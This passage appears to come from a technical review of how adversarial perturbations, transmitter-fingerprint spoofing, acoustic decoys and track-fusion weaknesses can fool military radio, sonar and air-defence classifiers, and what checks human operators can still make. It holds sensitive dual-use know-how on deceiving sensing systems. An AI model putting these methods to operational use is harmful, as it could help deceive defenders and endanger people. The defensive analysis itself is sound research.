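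Transmitter fingerprinting tries to identify the individual radio that sent a signal. Even radios made in the same factory have slightly different flaws, such as a frequency offset, a small mismatch between the I and Q circuits, or an amplifier that distorts strong signals. These flaws are too small to disturb communication, but a classifier can learn to recognise each radio's combination of them. Wong and colleagues note that military transmitters are often harder to fingerprint than cheap consumer devices, because better hardware has fewer flaws.

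### Perturbations against modulation recognition

Research on fooling these classifiers began with *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (Sadeghi and Larsson, 2018). The paper used a public set of 220,000 simulated signals, each only 128 I/Q samples long, with 11 kinds of modulation. An attacker who knew the classifier and the exact signal could make the classifier get every signal wrong by adding a perturbation about as strong as the background noise.

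An attacker couldn't know the exact signal in advance, so the researchers also designed a universal perturbation, a single pattern that can be added to any signal. For each of 50 sample signals, they computed the change that would most increase the classifier's error, then took the direction that these changes had most in common. With a tenth of the signal's power, this pattern cut the classifier's accuracy by half and did far more damage than random noise of the same power. It worked nearly as well when they computed it on a different network and started it at a random moment, so an attacker wouldn't have to synchronise with the transmitter. They tested all of this only in computer simulation. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) still uses the method as one of its test attacks.

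Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems* that a defender can work out a single repeated pattern from signals whose content is already known, then subtract it. They instead trained a network to generate a very large number of different patterns. Against a defender who uses subtraction, the single pattern reduced a classifier's accuracy only from 69% to 67%, while their varied patterns reduced it to 23%.

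Wong and colleagues describe an experiment in which an attacker needed a stronger perturbation to make a classifier confuse distant kinds of modulation, such as analogue and digital, than to make it confuse closely related ones. The easiest errors to cause are therefore probably ones like mistaking BPSK for QPSK, which a reviewer can't see on a waterfall display.

### Perturbations against fingerprinting

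Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, recorded ten small transmitters that use LoRa, a low-power radio standard for sensors. Every packet starts with the same eight upward sweeps in frequency, so differences in that part come from the hardware or the path to the receiver. To identify the transmitter, the classifier used a spectrogram processed to cancel the effect of the path. A perturbation with a thousandth of the power of the original cut the classifier's accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2%, while random noise of equal power barely changed it.

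Ma and colleagues call the original and altered spectrograms "visually indistinguishable", but they judged this themselves from one pair of plots and didn't test it on other people. The similarity also matters less because all ten transmitters produce the same eight sweeps, so a reviewer could not have identified the transmitter from the clean plot either.

They also computed a universal perturbation using different transmitters and a different network from the victim's, and it still made the classifier misidentify 81.7% of packets. But the recordings were the only real radio signals in the study. The researchers added every perturbation to the classifier's input by computer, which they describe as the worst case. An opponent would need access to the digital record to do the same.

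Yuan and Sahay's results seem to show the opposite. They used Wi-Fi recordings from 30 transmitters and simulated an eavesdropper trying to tell whether a trusted device sent a signal. The transmitter adds a perturbation computed on a classifier that uses I/Q samples. An eavesdropper whose classifier uses spectrograms can still do about as well as the intended receiver, which knows about the perturbation and filters it out. According to Yuan and Sahay, the perturbation's energy is mainly at the highest or lowest frequencies, while the spectrogram classifier relies on those in the middle.

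The two studies are compatible because the attackers aimed at different targets. Ma and colleagues computed their perturbation on the spectrogram classifier, while the attacker in Yuan and Sahay's study didn't know that the eavesdropper was using spectrograms. A defender could run both kinds of classifier and ask a person to look when they disagree, but an attacker could defeat this by computing one perturbation that fools both.

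### Impersonating a transmitter over the air

Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026), in *Replicating the Signature*, mimicked the transmitter fingerprints of Bluetooth devices. Yuan and Sahay had also stated that nobody could mimic a transmitter's fingerprint, because another device's defects are too difficult to copy. Attackers had earlier tried recording and replaying a packet, but the replaying radio adds its own flaws to the signal. Other methods required access to the victim's classifier.

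In the new attack, the attacker first records a packet from the target device. A neural network then estimates eight flaws in the device's hardware, including its frequency offset and the mismatch between its I and Q circuits. Training the network doesn't require the true values of these flaws. A fixed formula rebuilds the packet from the network's estimates, and training reduces the difference between the rebuilt packet and the recording. The attacker can then write a new message and give it the same flaws. An optional last step adds a small perturbation computed on the attacker's own classifier.

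With 12 devices, the victim's classifier attributed more than 97% of the false packets to the device the attacker was imitating. With 31 devices, the rate fell to between 39.6% and 50.3%, depending on the version of the attack, whereas guessing would give about 3%. These figures are for packets fed directly into the classifier. Albousayri and Hamdaoui also transmitted false packets from 1.5 metres away, with and without a metal sheet in between, and from 7 metres away in a room with many reflections. They describe the attack as highly effective.

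That is stronger evidence than a simulation, but the distances were short and the devices were cheap development boards. A military radio with smaller flaws might be harder to imitate. The attack's success also depended on the classifier, and was lowest against one that used the change in phase from sample to sample.

These packets would look normal to a reviewer on a waterfall plot because they are ordinary Bluetooth transmissions of the usual width and length. They are spoofed rather than a disguise for someone else's signal, so there is no true signal underneath for the reviewer to recognise.

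### Substitutes for "invisible"

Radio researchers knew they couldn't simply borrow the idea of a change too small to see, and have used at least four measures instead.

Sadeghi and Larsson proposed two ratios. The perturbation-to-noise ratio divides the perturbation's power by the noise power, and they call a perturbation "(quasi) imperceptible" if this ratio is 1 or less. The perturbation-to-signal ratio divides the perturbation's power by the signal's power. Ma and colleagues use the perturbation-to-signal ratio and note that raising it makes an attack less stealthy.

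The third measure is the bit-error rate, the share of bits that a receiver gets wrong. *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning* (Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller, 2019) calls a change imperceptible if the receiver can filter it out and make about as few errors as before. In the paper's example, a transmitter disguises its BPSK signal as QPSK to escape an enemy jammer that attacks only BPSK, but friendly receivers must still be able to read the message.

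To make their perturbations look like natural noise, Bahramali and colleagues trained a second network, a discriminator, to tell the two apart, and trained the attack to fool it. The discriminator's F1 score, which penalizes both missed perturbations and false alarms, fell from 0.99 to 0.6 (guessing would score 0.5).

| Measure | When the perturbation counts as hidden | Whose perception it models |
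|---|---|---|
| Perturbation-to-noise ratio | It is no stronger than the noise | A receiver that can't pick out anything weaker than its own noise |
| Perturbation-to-signal ratio | It is much weaker than the signal | Someone comparing power levels |
| Bit-error rate | The message still decodes | The intended receiver, who may be on the attacker's side |
| Resemblance to noise | A discriminator can't tell it from noise | A neural network trained to look for it |

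None of these represents a person looking at a waterfall display. Wong and colleagues say explicitly that perceptibility in radio is "machine defined, not human defined".

The measures can also disagree. *White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the LoRa study, used a perturbation 35 decibels below the signal, in recordings where the signal was about 70 decibels above the noise. The perturbation was therefore roughly 35 decibels above the noise, or more than 3,000 times as strong. This comparison is rough because the researchers added the perturbation to the spectrogram, not to the radio signal. Although the perturbation was enormous relative to the noise, it was tiny relative to the signal, and the researchers could barely see it.

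A simple example shows why. Take a signal with power 1, noise with power 0.1 and a perturbation with power 0.01. The perturbation is 20 decibels below the signal and 10 below the noise. If it is unrelated to both, the total power in the band rises from 1.10 to 1.11, which is

10 × log₁₀(1.11 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 0.04 decibels

No one would see the rise on a waterfall that spreads 80 decibels over 256 colours, because the colour changes every 0.3 decibels and the rise is about an eighth of that. The power in a single cell of pure noise also varies by far more from frame to frame, with a standard deviation of about 5.6 decibels.

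Software could average out the variation. For a signal 1 MHz wide, a tenth of a second of data would be enough to measure a 0.9% rise in power. But the software would need the expected power for comparison, and received power changes by more than 0.9% when somebody walks past the antenna.

How visible the perturbation is depends on how it spreads over frequency. A signal 1 MHz wide covers about 51 bins. If the attacker put all of the perturbation into one of them, that bin would rise by 1.7 decibels and might show as a faint line. If the attacker put it into an empty bin just outside the signal, that bin would rise by nearly 8 decibels, which an attentive reviewer would probably notice. Some researchers now check for this. *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025), which designs perturbations to hide a signal's modulation from eavesdroppers, compares the spectra of five kinds of perturbation as well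 as the altered waveforms.

### What a person can test with instruments

A reviewer who has the I/Q samples can check much more than one who has only the waterfall. But someone must have saved the samples, and a receiver recording 20 million samples a second, with two bytes each for I and Q, produces 288 gigabytes an hour.

The simplest test is to decode the signal. If a signal is labelled QPSK but a BPSK decoder produces a packet with a valid checksum, the label is almost certainly wrong. The reviewer needs to know the format but not the meaning of the message, which may be encrypted. Decoding also exposes attacks that corrupt the data. When Albousayri and Hamdaoui tried to impersonate devices with an ordinary perturbation strong enough to succeed 63% of the time, nearly 15% of the bits were wrong. The false packets made with their own method decode normally, so this test can't show who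 sent them.

A constellation plot is often the best check on a modulation label. Software finds when each symbol arrives and plots the tip of the arrow as a dot. BPSK gives two clusters of dots, QPSK four and 16QAM sixteen. With the powers in the example above, the two BPSK clusters are 2 units apart. Noise scatters the dots by about 0.22 units in each direction, and the perturbation typically moves them by about 0.1, so the reviewer still sees two clusters, whatever label the classifier assigns. With 16QAM at the same power, neighbouring clusters are only 0.63 units apart, so they overlap even without an attack and the plot gives the reviewer much less evidence.

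The plot is also a rendering of the signal, and it loses some information. The software has to remove any frequency offset before drawing it, because otherwise the dots would smear into rings. That offset is one of the clues to which radio was transmitting.

The peak-to-average power ratio is a signal's highest momentary power divided by its average power. It differs between kinds of modulation. It stays the same if distance weakens the whole signal equally, but overlapping reflections can change it. A single reading is weak evidence because the ratio also depends on the data in the message.

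Direction of arrival can help to identify a transmitter, but measuring it requires at least two antennas. If they are half a wavelength apart, a signal from an angle θ to one side of straight ahead reaches them with a phase difference of 180° × sin θ, or 90° for a transmitter 30° to the side. An impostor can copy a radio's flaws, but a signal from the wrong direction is still good evidence of spoofing if the reviewer knows where the real radio is. The reviewer can't use direction to detect a transmitter disguising its own signal, because the signal and the perturbation leave the same antenna. Indoors or among buildings, the strongest signal may also be a reflection that arrives from a different direction.

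### Statistical tests for altered signals

Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller used the peak-to-average ratio to test for altered signals. On synthetic signals with four kinds of modulation, a simple one-step attack reduced a classifier's accuracy from 99.9% to 48.2%. They compared the ratios of altered and genuine signals with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The test's p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same source.

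| Modulation | 50 altered and 50 genuine signals | 200 altered and 200 genuine signals | Two sets of 50 genuine signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 0.00003 | under 0.00001 | 0.004 |
| QPSK | 0.0004 | 0.00006 | 0.24 |
| 8PSK | 0.00007 | under 0.00001 | 0.36 |
| 16QAM | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.51 |

The test easily detects altered signals for the three simpler modulations but needs 200 signals to detect them for 16QAM. The last column is a control, so it should contain no very small values, but it does for BPSK. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the test would have wrongly flagged a set of 50 genuine signals there as altered.

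A second test uses entropy, −Σ p log p, to measure how evenly the classifier spreads probability across the possible labels. On genuine signals, the classifier nearly always gave one label most of the probability, but on altered signals it often spread the probability more evenly. With only 50 signals, the p-values were below 0.00001 for all four kinds of modulation. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller caution that a real radio path would also shift these probabilities, and they hadn't checked whether the test would still work under those conditions.

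Both tests work on batches, so a reviewer can learn that something is wrong with a group of signals, but not which signals are wrong or what the right labels are. Every signal in the altered batches was altered, so an attacker who changed only one signal in fifty would be much harder to catch. The experiment also used only one attack, which wasn't designed to evade the tests.

A year later, Wong and colleagues pointed out that attackers who know about a check can account for it when they calculate the perturbation, and will probably get past it as they get past the classifier. The checks also take computing power that a small field receiver may not have. Wong and colleagues prefer to train the classifier in advance to resist attack. When Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller trained their classifier on altered signals, its accuracy under attack rose from 48.2% to 76.6%, but nearly a quarter of the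 labels were still wrong.

Other defenses, such as the one in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026), try to clean the signal before it reaches the classifier. This leaves the reviewer fewer wrong labels to catch if it works, but the reviewer gets no warning if it fails and has the same waterfall as before.

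## Sonar displays and sound

Much of the sound in the sea is within the range of human hearing, and navies have trained people to listen to it since the First World War. Nobody can hear radar echoes or radio waves directly, so reviewers have to learn to read pictures of them. Sonar operators should therefore be the most likely to be able to interpret sensor data independently.

### What the operator receives

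Water absorbs radio waves quickly, and cameras work underwater only at close range, as Aubard, Madureira and colleagues (2024) explain in *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics*. Ships and underwater vehicles therefore rely on sound.

Passive sonar detects sound without sending any out. Underwater microphones, called hydrophones, pick up the noise of propellers, engines and pumps, along with waves, rain and marine life. Software combines the signals from several hydrophones to emphasise sound from one direction, and the operator can listen to the result on headphones and see it plotted on a screen. A single brief observation gives the direction of a source but usually not its distance. Submarines favour passive sonar because it doesn't reveal their position.

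Active sonar sends a pulse of sound and times the echo. Sound travels at about 1,500 metres a second in seawater, so an echo that returns after four seconds comes from three kilometres away. The operator sees a mark at that distance and bearing, and can often hear the echo too. An object approaching at 5 metres a second raises the pitch of a 3,500 Hz pulse by about 23 Hz, which helps the operator distinguish a moving submarine from a rock.

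Side-scan sonar is an active sonar that makes pictures of the seabed. A vehicle sends pulses out to both sides, and software turns the echoes from each pulse into one line of an image. The pulses are usually too high-pitched to hear, so a reviewer has only the picture, which has speckle and shadows like a SAR image. The reviewer can use the shadows to work out how tall objects are. If the sonar is 10 metres above a flat seabed, and an object's shadow is 4 metres long and ends 40 metres to the side of the sonar, the object is 10 × 4 ÷ 40 = 1 metre tall.

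Listening is therefore mainly an advantage in passive sonar, where operators also use two specialised displays.

### Lines and beats

A LOFARgram (from "low-frequency analysis and recording") is a spectrogram with very long frames. A ten-second frame can separate tones about a tenth of a hertz apart. Machinery running at a steady speed, such as a pump or generator, emits sound at fixed frequencies, which appear as narrow lines down the plot. The lines bend if the machine speeds up.

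DEMON stands for "detection of envelope modulation on noise", and it shows how the loudness of a propeller's hiss changes. A fast propeller makes bubbles that collapse with a hiss covering thousands of hertz. The hiss swells as each blade passes through the uneven flow behind the hull. A simple model is

x(t) = [1 + m cos(2πft)] · n(t)

where n(t) is the hiss, f is how often it swells each second, and m is how strongly it swells. The spectrum of x has no line at f, because n is random and averages to zero. But n² is never negative, so if software squares x and smooths the result, it gets a curve that rises and falls f times a second. The spectrum of that curve does have a line at f.

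A listener can do something similar without software. People can't hear a 10 Hz tone, but they can hear a hiss that flutters ten times a second. Sonar operators learn to count slower beats.

### A five-bladed propeller

Suppose a five-blade propeller turns 120 times a minute, or twice a second. The shaft rate is then 2 Hz and the blade rate is 5 × 2 = 10 Hz. The noise doesn't rise and fall in a perfectly smooth wave, so the DEMON display also shows harmonics at 20, 30 and 40 Hz. Small differences between the blades add fainter lines at 2, 4, 6 and 8 Hz. The operator divides the 10 Hz blade rate by the 2 Hz shaft rate to find that the propeller has five blades.

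The fainter lines matter because other propellers have the same blade rate:

| Blades | Turns a minute | Shaft rate | Blade rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 3.3 Hz | 10 Hz |
| 4 | 150 | 2.5 Hz | 10 Hz |
| 5 | 120 | 2 Hz | 10 Hz |

If a classifier labels this contact as a fishing boat that the operator knows has a three-bladed propeller, the lines at 2 and 10 Hz are a good reason to doubt the label. A perturbation can fool a classifier without moving these lines. To fool the operator, an attacker would have to hide the 2 Hz line and add a false one at 3.3 Hz.

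Blade count is more useful for ruling labels out than for confirming them. *UA-Bench* (Sun, An and colleagues, 2026) used computer-generated ship noise in which surface vessels had three to five propeller blades and underwater vehicles had five or seven. Under those rules, a count of seven would rule out a surface vessel, but a count of five would fit either group.

### How well operators use the clues

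The most detailed figures on sonar operators come from *Research on Factors Influencing the Interpretation of Sonar Signals* (Mackie, 1974), which summarises several years of experiments for the US Navy, mostly on submarine crews. In one experiment, experienced operators classified each recorded contact four times, with more help each time.

| What the operator had done or seen | Correct classifications |
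|---|---|
| Listened for 10 seconds | 39% |
| Listened for as long as they liked, up to 5 minutes | 44% |
| Judged eight standard clues one by one and counted the beats | 49% |
| Seen the correct clues and beat count | 57% |

The operators had several classes to choose from, so these scores are more impressive than the same scores would be on a yes-or-no question. But even with the correct clues on the screen, they got 43% wrong. One reason, according to Mackie, is that threatening and harmless vessels often sound alike. An operator can therefore have good grounds to doubt a label without knowing the correct one.

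Hearing a clue was easier than using it to classify a vessel. After 15 hours of training and testing, people with no experience of classifying targets were right 76% of the time about whether a clue was present, about as often as experienced petty officers. Most of them classified vessels only about 10 percentage points better than chance, but a group that had also learned a fixed procedure for using the clues did 19 points better than chance. Operators at sea may not improve much with experience alone, because they often never find out what a contact was.

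Another experiment is more worrying for anyone who checks machine labels. The researchers told experienced sonarmen what each recording might be. The suggestion was true for half the recordings and false but plausible for the rest. The suggestions changed which clues the men reported hearing, partly according to their stereotypes of each kind of vessel. Mackie gives no figures for this, and the detailed report was confidential. It is also unclear whether the men heard the sounds differently or were just more willing to report what they expected.

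A machine's label is also a suggestion, so an operator who reads "fishing boat" before putting on the headphones may hear a three-bladed rhythm that isn't there and then count it as independent support for the label. In the Haifa experiments, cues mainly changed how much evidence SAR analysts wanted before marking a target, whereas in Mackie's study the suggestion affected the evidence operators reported. Operators could write down the clues they hear before the label appears, although Mackie didn't test this precaution.

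Operators did better with sound and a visual display together than with sound alone, though submarine crews at the time seldom used the display for classification. Operators also did better when they could compare a contact with taped recordings of known vessels, and the weaker operators gained most. Both aids should be much easier to provide now.

Peltier, Guillory and colleagues (2024), in *Performance during a Task That Simulates Passive Sonar Operator Duties*, studied workload with a simulator that people without sonar experience can learn quickly. Participants watched for signals on a screen and sorted them into categories. They made more errors when many signals appeared at once and the signals were weakest. An opponent might be able to create those conditions by adding faint false contacts, even if none of them were convincing.

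### Attacks on the digital record

*Adversarial Attacks in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition with Deep Learning Models* (Remote Sensing, 2023) presents its attack as the first on software that recognises ships by their noise. Researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology cut real recordings from two datasets, ShipsEar and DeepShip, into five-second clips. They converted each clip to a Mel-spectrogram, which uses narrow frequency bands at low pitches and wide ones at high pitches, roughly like human hearing. Four neural networks then labelled the type of ship.

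Without an attack, the networks were right over 90% of the time on ShipsEar and about 78% on DeepShip. The strongest perturbations reduced accuracy to below 25% on ShipsEar and below 20% on DeepShip. A version of the attack that builds up the change in many small steps reduced the accuracy of three of the networks almost to zero on DeepShip.

The researchers made these changes to the finished spectrogram, a table of numbers computed from the sound, and didn't make a sound that would produce the altered table. Making such a sound would be harder because the frames of a spectrogram, which are the columns of the table, normally overlap. A sound that changes one column also changes the columns next to it, so most arbitrary changes to the table don't correspond to any sound.

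To use this attack, an opponent would need write access to the spectrogram after the software makes it and before it reaches the classifier. The operator's headphones and DEMON display would probably still get the unaltered recording. Counting propeller blades works best in this situation.

The researchers call the perturbations imperceptible to both eye and ear. They base this on comparing pictures and on signal-to-noise ratios of 14 to 25 decibels, which mean the perturbation had between about 1/25 and 1/300 of the original's power. They report no tests on people, and the attack produced no altered audio to listen to.

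The classifier's spectrogram also had less detail than a LOFARgram. Its 128 bands covered frequencies up to 8,000 Hz. By the standard formula for the Mel scale, the lowest bands are about 14 Hz apart, so the classifier couldn't reliably separate tones at 50 and 55 Hz, which would be far apart on a LOFARgram.

A wrong label is weak evidence of an attack, because these classifiers often fail without one. Heat maps in the Remote Sensing study suggest that one network relied on background noise. The researchers also split the data by clip rather than by recording, so clips of the same ship in the same water could have appeared in both training and testing. According to *Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks* (2025), accuracy can fall by ten percentage points or more when the distance to the ship or the shape of the seabed changes. An operator should reject a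 label that doesn't fit the propeller, but would usually be wrong to conclude that someone had tampered with the data.

### An attack on side-scan images

*Lambertian-based Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning-based Underwater Side-Scan Sonar Image Classification* (2023) tries to take account of how a sonar image forms. A Lambertian surface scatters sound in all directions, and its brightness depends on the angle at which the sound strikes it. In the usual version of the model, a point's brightness is

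I = Φ · R · cos θ

where Φ is the strength of the sound arriving there, R is how well the seabed reflects it, and θ is the angle between the incoming sound and a line at right angles to the surface. The attack splits an image into three such parameters, adjusts them to raise the classifier's error, and rebuilds the image from the new values.

This attack cut a network's accuracy on a set of images with three categories to 7.31% when applied in a single step, and to zero when applied in repeated steps. Random guessing would give about 33%. When the attack was designed to produce a specific wrong label, the network gave that label 97% of the time.

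The rebuilt images fit the model better than arbitrary pixel changes would, but this doesn't mean anyone could produce them in the sea. An opponent might change how well a patch of seabed reflects sound by covering it with gravel or matting, or change its slope by digging, but the strength of the incoming sound depends largely on the victim's sonar. A computed pattern would also have to line up with the sonar's view, which shifts with every pass. Until someone lays such a pattern on the seabed and images it, the attack should be grouped with changes to the digital record.

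A reviewer has no sound to check here, but can compare the label with the object's outline and shadow. Rebuilding the image from the original echoes would reveal an edit to the image file, as with SAR.

### Adding a sound to the water

*Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals* (Bassett, Van Dellen and Austin, 2024) describes an attack closer to one that could exist in water. In the scenario, a submarine tries to pass a listening device unnoticed while a separate underwater loudspeaker plays a sound that mixes with the submarine's noise on its way to the device. The researchers calculated how both sounds would spread through the water, then worked backwards to find what the loudspeaker should play to fool the classifier.

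Three networks originally classified between 95.88% and 97.75% of the spectrograms correctly. With the loudspeaker on, two misclassified every spectrogram and the third classified one out of 800 correctly. The added sound was often much weaker than the submarine's. In one example, added sound with a tenth of the submarine's amplitude changed a network's output from 99% confidence that there was an intruder to 99.99% confidence that there was none.

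The simulated water was a flat square 100 metres across, with no surface or seabed to reflect sound and nothing moving in it. The "submarine" emitted a single pure tone, and any tone of 400 Hz or below counted as an intruder. Bassett and colleagues also computed a new sound for each spectrogram, taking its background noise into account. A real attacker can't know in advance what noise will reach the device. They leave it to future work to find a sound that succeeds whatever the noise.

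An operator would probably have caught the attack in the example above, because the loudspeaker added sound without removing the submarine's 260 Hz tone. Each frame of the classifier's spectrogram lasted only about 11 milliseconds, so it could barely separate tones less than about 94 Hz apart. A display with one-second frames can separate tones about 1 Hz apart, so an operator could see that the submarine's tone was well below 400 Hz. No rule this simple identifies real submarines, so an operator at sea would find it harder to decide.

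The coordinates in the study put the loudspeaker about 8 metres from the submarine and exactly in line with the submarine and the listening device. Both sounds therefore arrived from the same bearing, so direction would not have helped the operator tell them apart.

Research since then seems to have focused on better recognition rather than new attacks. *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things*, a survey from March 2026, still lists perturbations that could physically exist under water as a research gap. It also lists checking a sonar classifier against optical and magnetic sensors as a gap, which is relevant to human review. A metal hull can disturb a magnetic sensor regardless of what sound a loudspeaker plays.

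### Decoys that sound right

An acoustic decoy plays the noise of another vessel into the water. Navies have long used towed and self-propelled decoys to draw torpedoes and searchers away from real ships. A decoy doesn't have to exploit a weakness in a particular classifier. Its sound reaches both the classifier and the operator's headphones, so a good imitation can fool both, as the added tumours fooled both the radiologists and the software.

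Research on classifiers shows what such an imitation needs to contain. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Evidence*, trained a recogniser on simulated ship noise. The companion paper on detection, *From Signals to Evidence* (2026), builds its simulated noise from three parts:

s(t) = w₁ · s_tonal(t) + w₂ · s_mod(t) + w₃ · s_broad(t)

The first part is the machinery's steady tones, the second is the propeller's rhythm, and the third is continuous noise. The weights w set how loud each part is. Sun and colleagues generated ship noise with three to ten tones and continuous noise that gets louder and quieter at the shaft and blade rates.

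Zhang and colleagues built a recogniser that accurately identified four vessels, but they trained and tested it only on simulated recordings. Their result doesn't show that the same sound would fool a classifier trained on real ships, or an experienced operator. Nobody in these studies played the simulated sound through a loudspeaker in the sea.

Of the two passive displays, DEMON is probably the easier to deceive. A decoy can put lines at 2 and 10 Hz on it by playing hiss at a few thousand hertz and varying the loudness at those rates, which a small loudspeaker can do. A 30 Hz machinery tone is harder to fake, because its wavelength in water is 50 metres and a source a few metres long radiates such low sounds poorly. An operator who sees the right propeller rhythm but none of the low machinery lines that should go with it has some reason to be suspicious. But distance and background noise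 can also hide those lines, and a quiet submarine may have very few.

An operator can also check a contact with active sonar, because a small decoy naturally returns a weaker echo than a submarine. However, the decoy could record the pulse and send back a stronger copy, as a jammer does with radar. Sending a pulse also reveals where the searcher is, so a crew may not want to send one. Without active sonar, listening more carefully may only make the operator more confident in the wrong answer, because the propeller count and rhythm both fit a submarine.

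### How much listening remains

People have been under pressure to automate this work for at least half a century. Mackie describes early attempts to automate active sonar classification as costly and disappointing, though automating passive sonar had some success. By 1974, operators of some systems classified contacts entirely by eye. He warned against using computers to replace operators rather than to support their hearing and judgement.

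There is little public evidence on how much naval crews listen to sonar today. Peltier and colleagues built a visual simulator task to look like real submarine work and make similar mental demands. This suggests that watching displays has become a large part of the job, but not that crews have stopped listening. Underwater robots may act before anyone sees or hears the sonar data, because, as Aubard and colleagues describe, software on the vehicle that reacts at once is replacing specialists who examine the data after a mission.

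Some new recognisers use the same clues as operators. *Modulation Feature Enhancement with a Multi-Stage Attention Network* (2026) describes a classifier that takes DEMON spectra as input. An operator could check the classifier's label directly against the same spectra, but an opponent who altered the spectra before they reached the screen would mislead both the operator and the classifier.

The system by Zhang and colleagues goes further and gives its evidence in words. It estimates the shaft rate, blade rate and machinery lines, then bases its label on them. If it reports a shaft rate of 3.3 Hz but the operator's display has a line at 2 Hz, the operator can see where the software went wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing explanation may not reflect what a model used. A good decoy could also produce a wrong label even though every reported number matches the display.

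General-purpose AI models that accept sound cannot yet replace a trained listener. Sun and colleagues tested nine openly available models, without extra training, on 2,600 simulated underwater sounds in 13 classes. The models chose the right class between 2.0% and 13.1% of the time, while random guessing would be right 7.7% of the time. When they replaced the sounds with silence, no model's accuracy fell by more than about 4.7 percentage points, so the models were hardly using the sound.

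A person can listen to the sound only if someone kept the original recording. A Mel-spectrogram has no phase and too little detail at low frequencies to reproduce the sound faithfully or to make a proper LOFARgram. Saving storage is a poor reason to discard the recording, because one channel at 16,000 samples a second and two bytes a sample takes up about 115 megabytes an hour, compared with 288 gigabytes an hour for the radio receiver in the earlier example.

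## Fused tracks

Air-defence crews and staff in warships' operations rooms do much of their work from a map of track symbols. Software calculates each track in several steps, and an opponent can interfere with more than one of them.

### How detections become a track

Suppose a radar sweeps the sky every 4 seconds and is following an aircraft that flies straight away from it at 250 metres a second. The last estimate put the aircraft 20,000 metres away. The software first predicts where it should be at the next sweep, which is 20,000 + 250 × 4 = 21,000 metres. *Influence Diagrams for Robust Multi-Target Tracking* (2025) writes this step in a general form:

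x⁻ = Fx and P⁻ = FPFᵀ + Q

Here x holds the object's position and velocity, and F moves them forward by one interval. P is the uncertainty of the estimate, and Q is the uncertainty added between sweeps because the pilot may turn or change speed. The minus signs mark predictions. In this example, the predicted distance has a standard deviation of 90 metres.

The software then accepts only detections near the prediction, a step called gating. If the radar's measurements have a standard deviation of 120 metres, the difference between a genuine detection and the prediction has a standard deviation of √(90² + 120²) = 150 metres. A gate of three standard deviations therefore accepts any detection within 450 metres of the prediction.

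Now a detection arrives at 21,200 metres. It passes the gate, so the software moves the estimate part of the way towards it. This fraction is called the gain. In a Kalman filter, the standard method, it is 90² ÷ (90² + 120²) = 0.36 here, so the new estimate is 21,000 + 0.36 × 200 = 21,072 metres, and its standard deviation falls to 72 metres.

*State Estimation* (2026) points out that matching detections to tracks is trivial when there is only one object and hardly any false detections. It becomes hard when several aircraft fly close together or the radar picks up clutter. The simplest programs give each track the closest detection. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that a track without a detection counts as missed for that sweep, and a detection without a track may start a new track.

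Other programs don't immediately choose a single detection. Joint probabilistic data association updates a track with all the detections in its gate, weighting each by how likely it is to belong to the track. Suppose one detection lies 200 metres beyond the prediction and another 100 metres short of it. If the program gives the first a probability of 0.5, the second 0.3, and a missed detection 0.2, the combined mismatch is 0.5 × 200 − 0.3 × 100 = 70 metres. With the same gain, the track moves 25 metres beyond the prediction, to a place where the radar detected nothing. The method also increases the track's uncertainty when the candidates disagree. Multiple-hypothesis tracking keeps several possible histories and drops the unlikely ones later.

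With more than one sensor, the software also has to convert every report to a common coordinate system and clock, then match the reports that describe the same object. Ships and batteries exchange finished tracks too, so a program may have to check whether a track from another ship is new or duplicates one of its own.

### How a track gets its identity

Systems identify tracks using both rules and messages. The American Patriot air-defence system sorts tracks into aircraft and several kinds of missile. It uses features such as the flight profile, the point of origin and whether the object is obeying airspace orders (Bode and Watts, 2021, *Meaning-less Human Control*). Armed forces also use identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a radio sends a coded request and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but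 the lack of a reply could mean an enemy, an airliner without military equipment, or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

Once a track has an identity, the software carries that identity forward from sweep to sweep. If two aircraft cross and the software swaps their detections, each may continue under the other's identity.

Something similar may have contributed to one of the worst accidents in naval air defence. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. *Machine Failing* (2024) recounts a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway. The airliner first had track number 4474. The ship's Aegis combat system may then have automatically changed this to 4131, a number that another ship, USS Sides, had entered. When the crew asked for an update on 4474 moments later, that number belonged to a US Navy aircraft landing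 on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. If so, the crew saw accurate data about the wrong aircraft, which would explain why several people reported that the airliner was descending when it was climbing. They may also have misread decreasing range as decreasing altitude.

### What the symbol leaves out

A typical track symbol shows a position, a direction of travel and an identity, but not which sensors contributed or how uncertain they were. It may look the same whether the position is accurate to within 72 metres or two kilometres.

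The fused track also omits rejected detections. If a second radar keeps placing the object a kilometre from the track, the tracker discards those reports because they fall outside its gate, or uses them to start another track. The reviewer sees either one symbol that doesn't show the disagreement, or two symbols with no sign that they represent the same object.

For deception, the most important omission is whether two sources share an input. Suppose a report is nine times as likely when an aircraft is hostile as when it is friendly, and that hostile and friendly were equally likely beforehand. One ship's report makes the probability of "hostile" 90%. An independent report from a second ship raises it to 81 ÷ 82, or 98.8%. If the second ship only passed on the first ship's report, the probability should stay at 90%, but software that treats the two reports as independent will still calculate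 98.8%.

A system may let the reviewer see a list of a track's sources. This helps if the list goes back to the original sensors and doesn't stop at the ship that forwarded the track.

### Moving a track a little at a time

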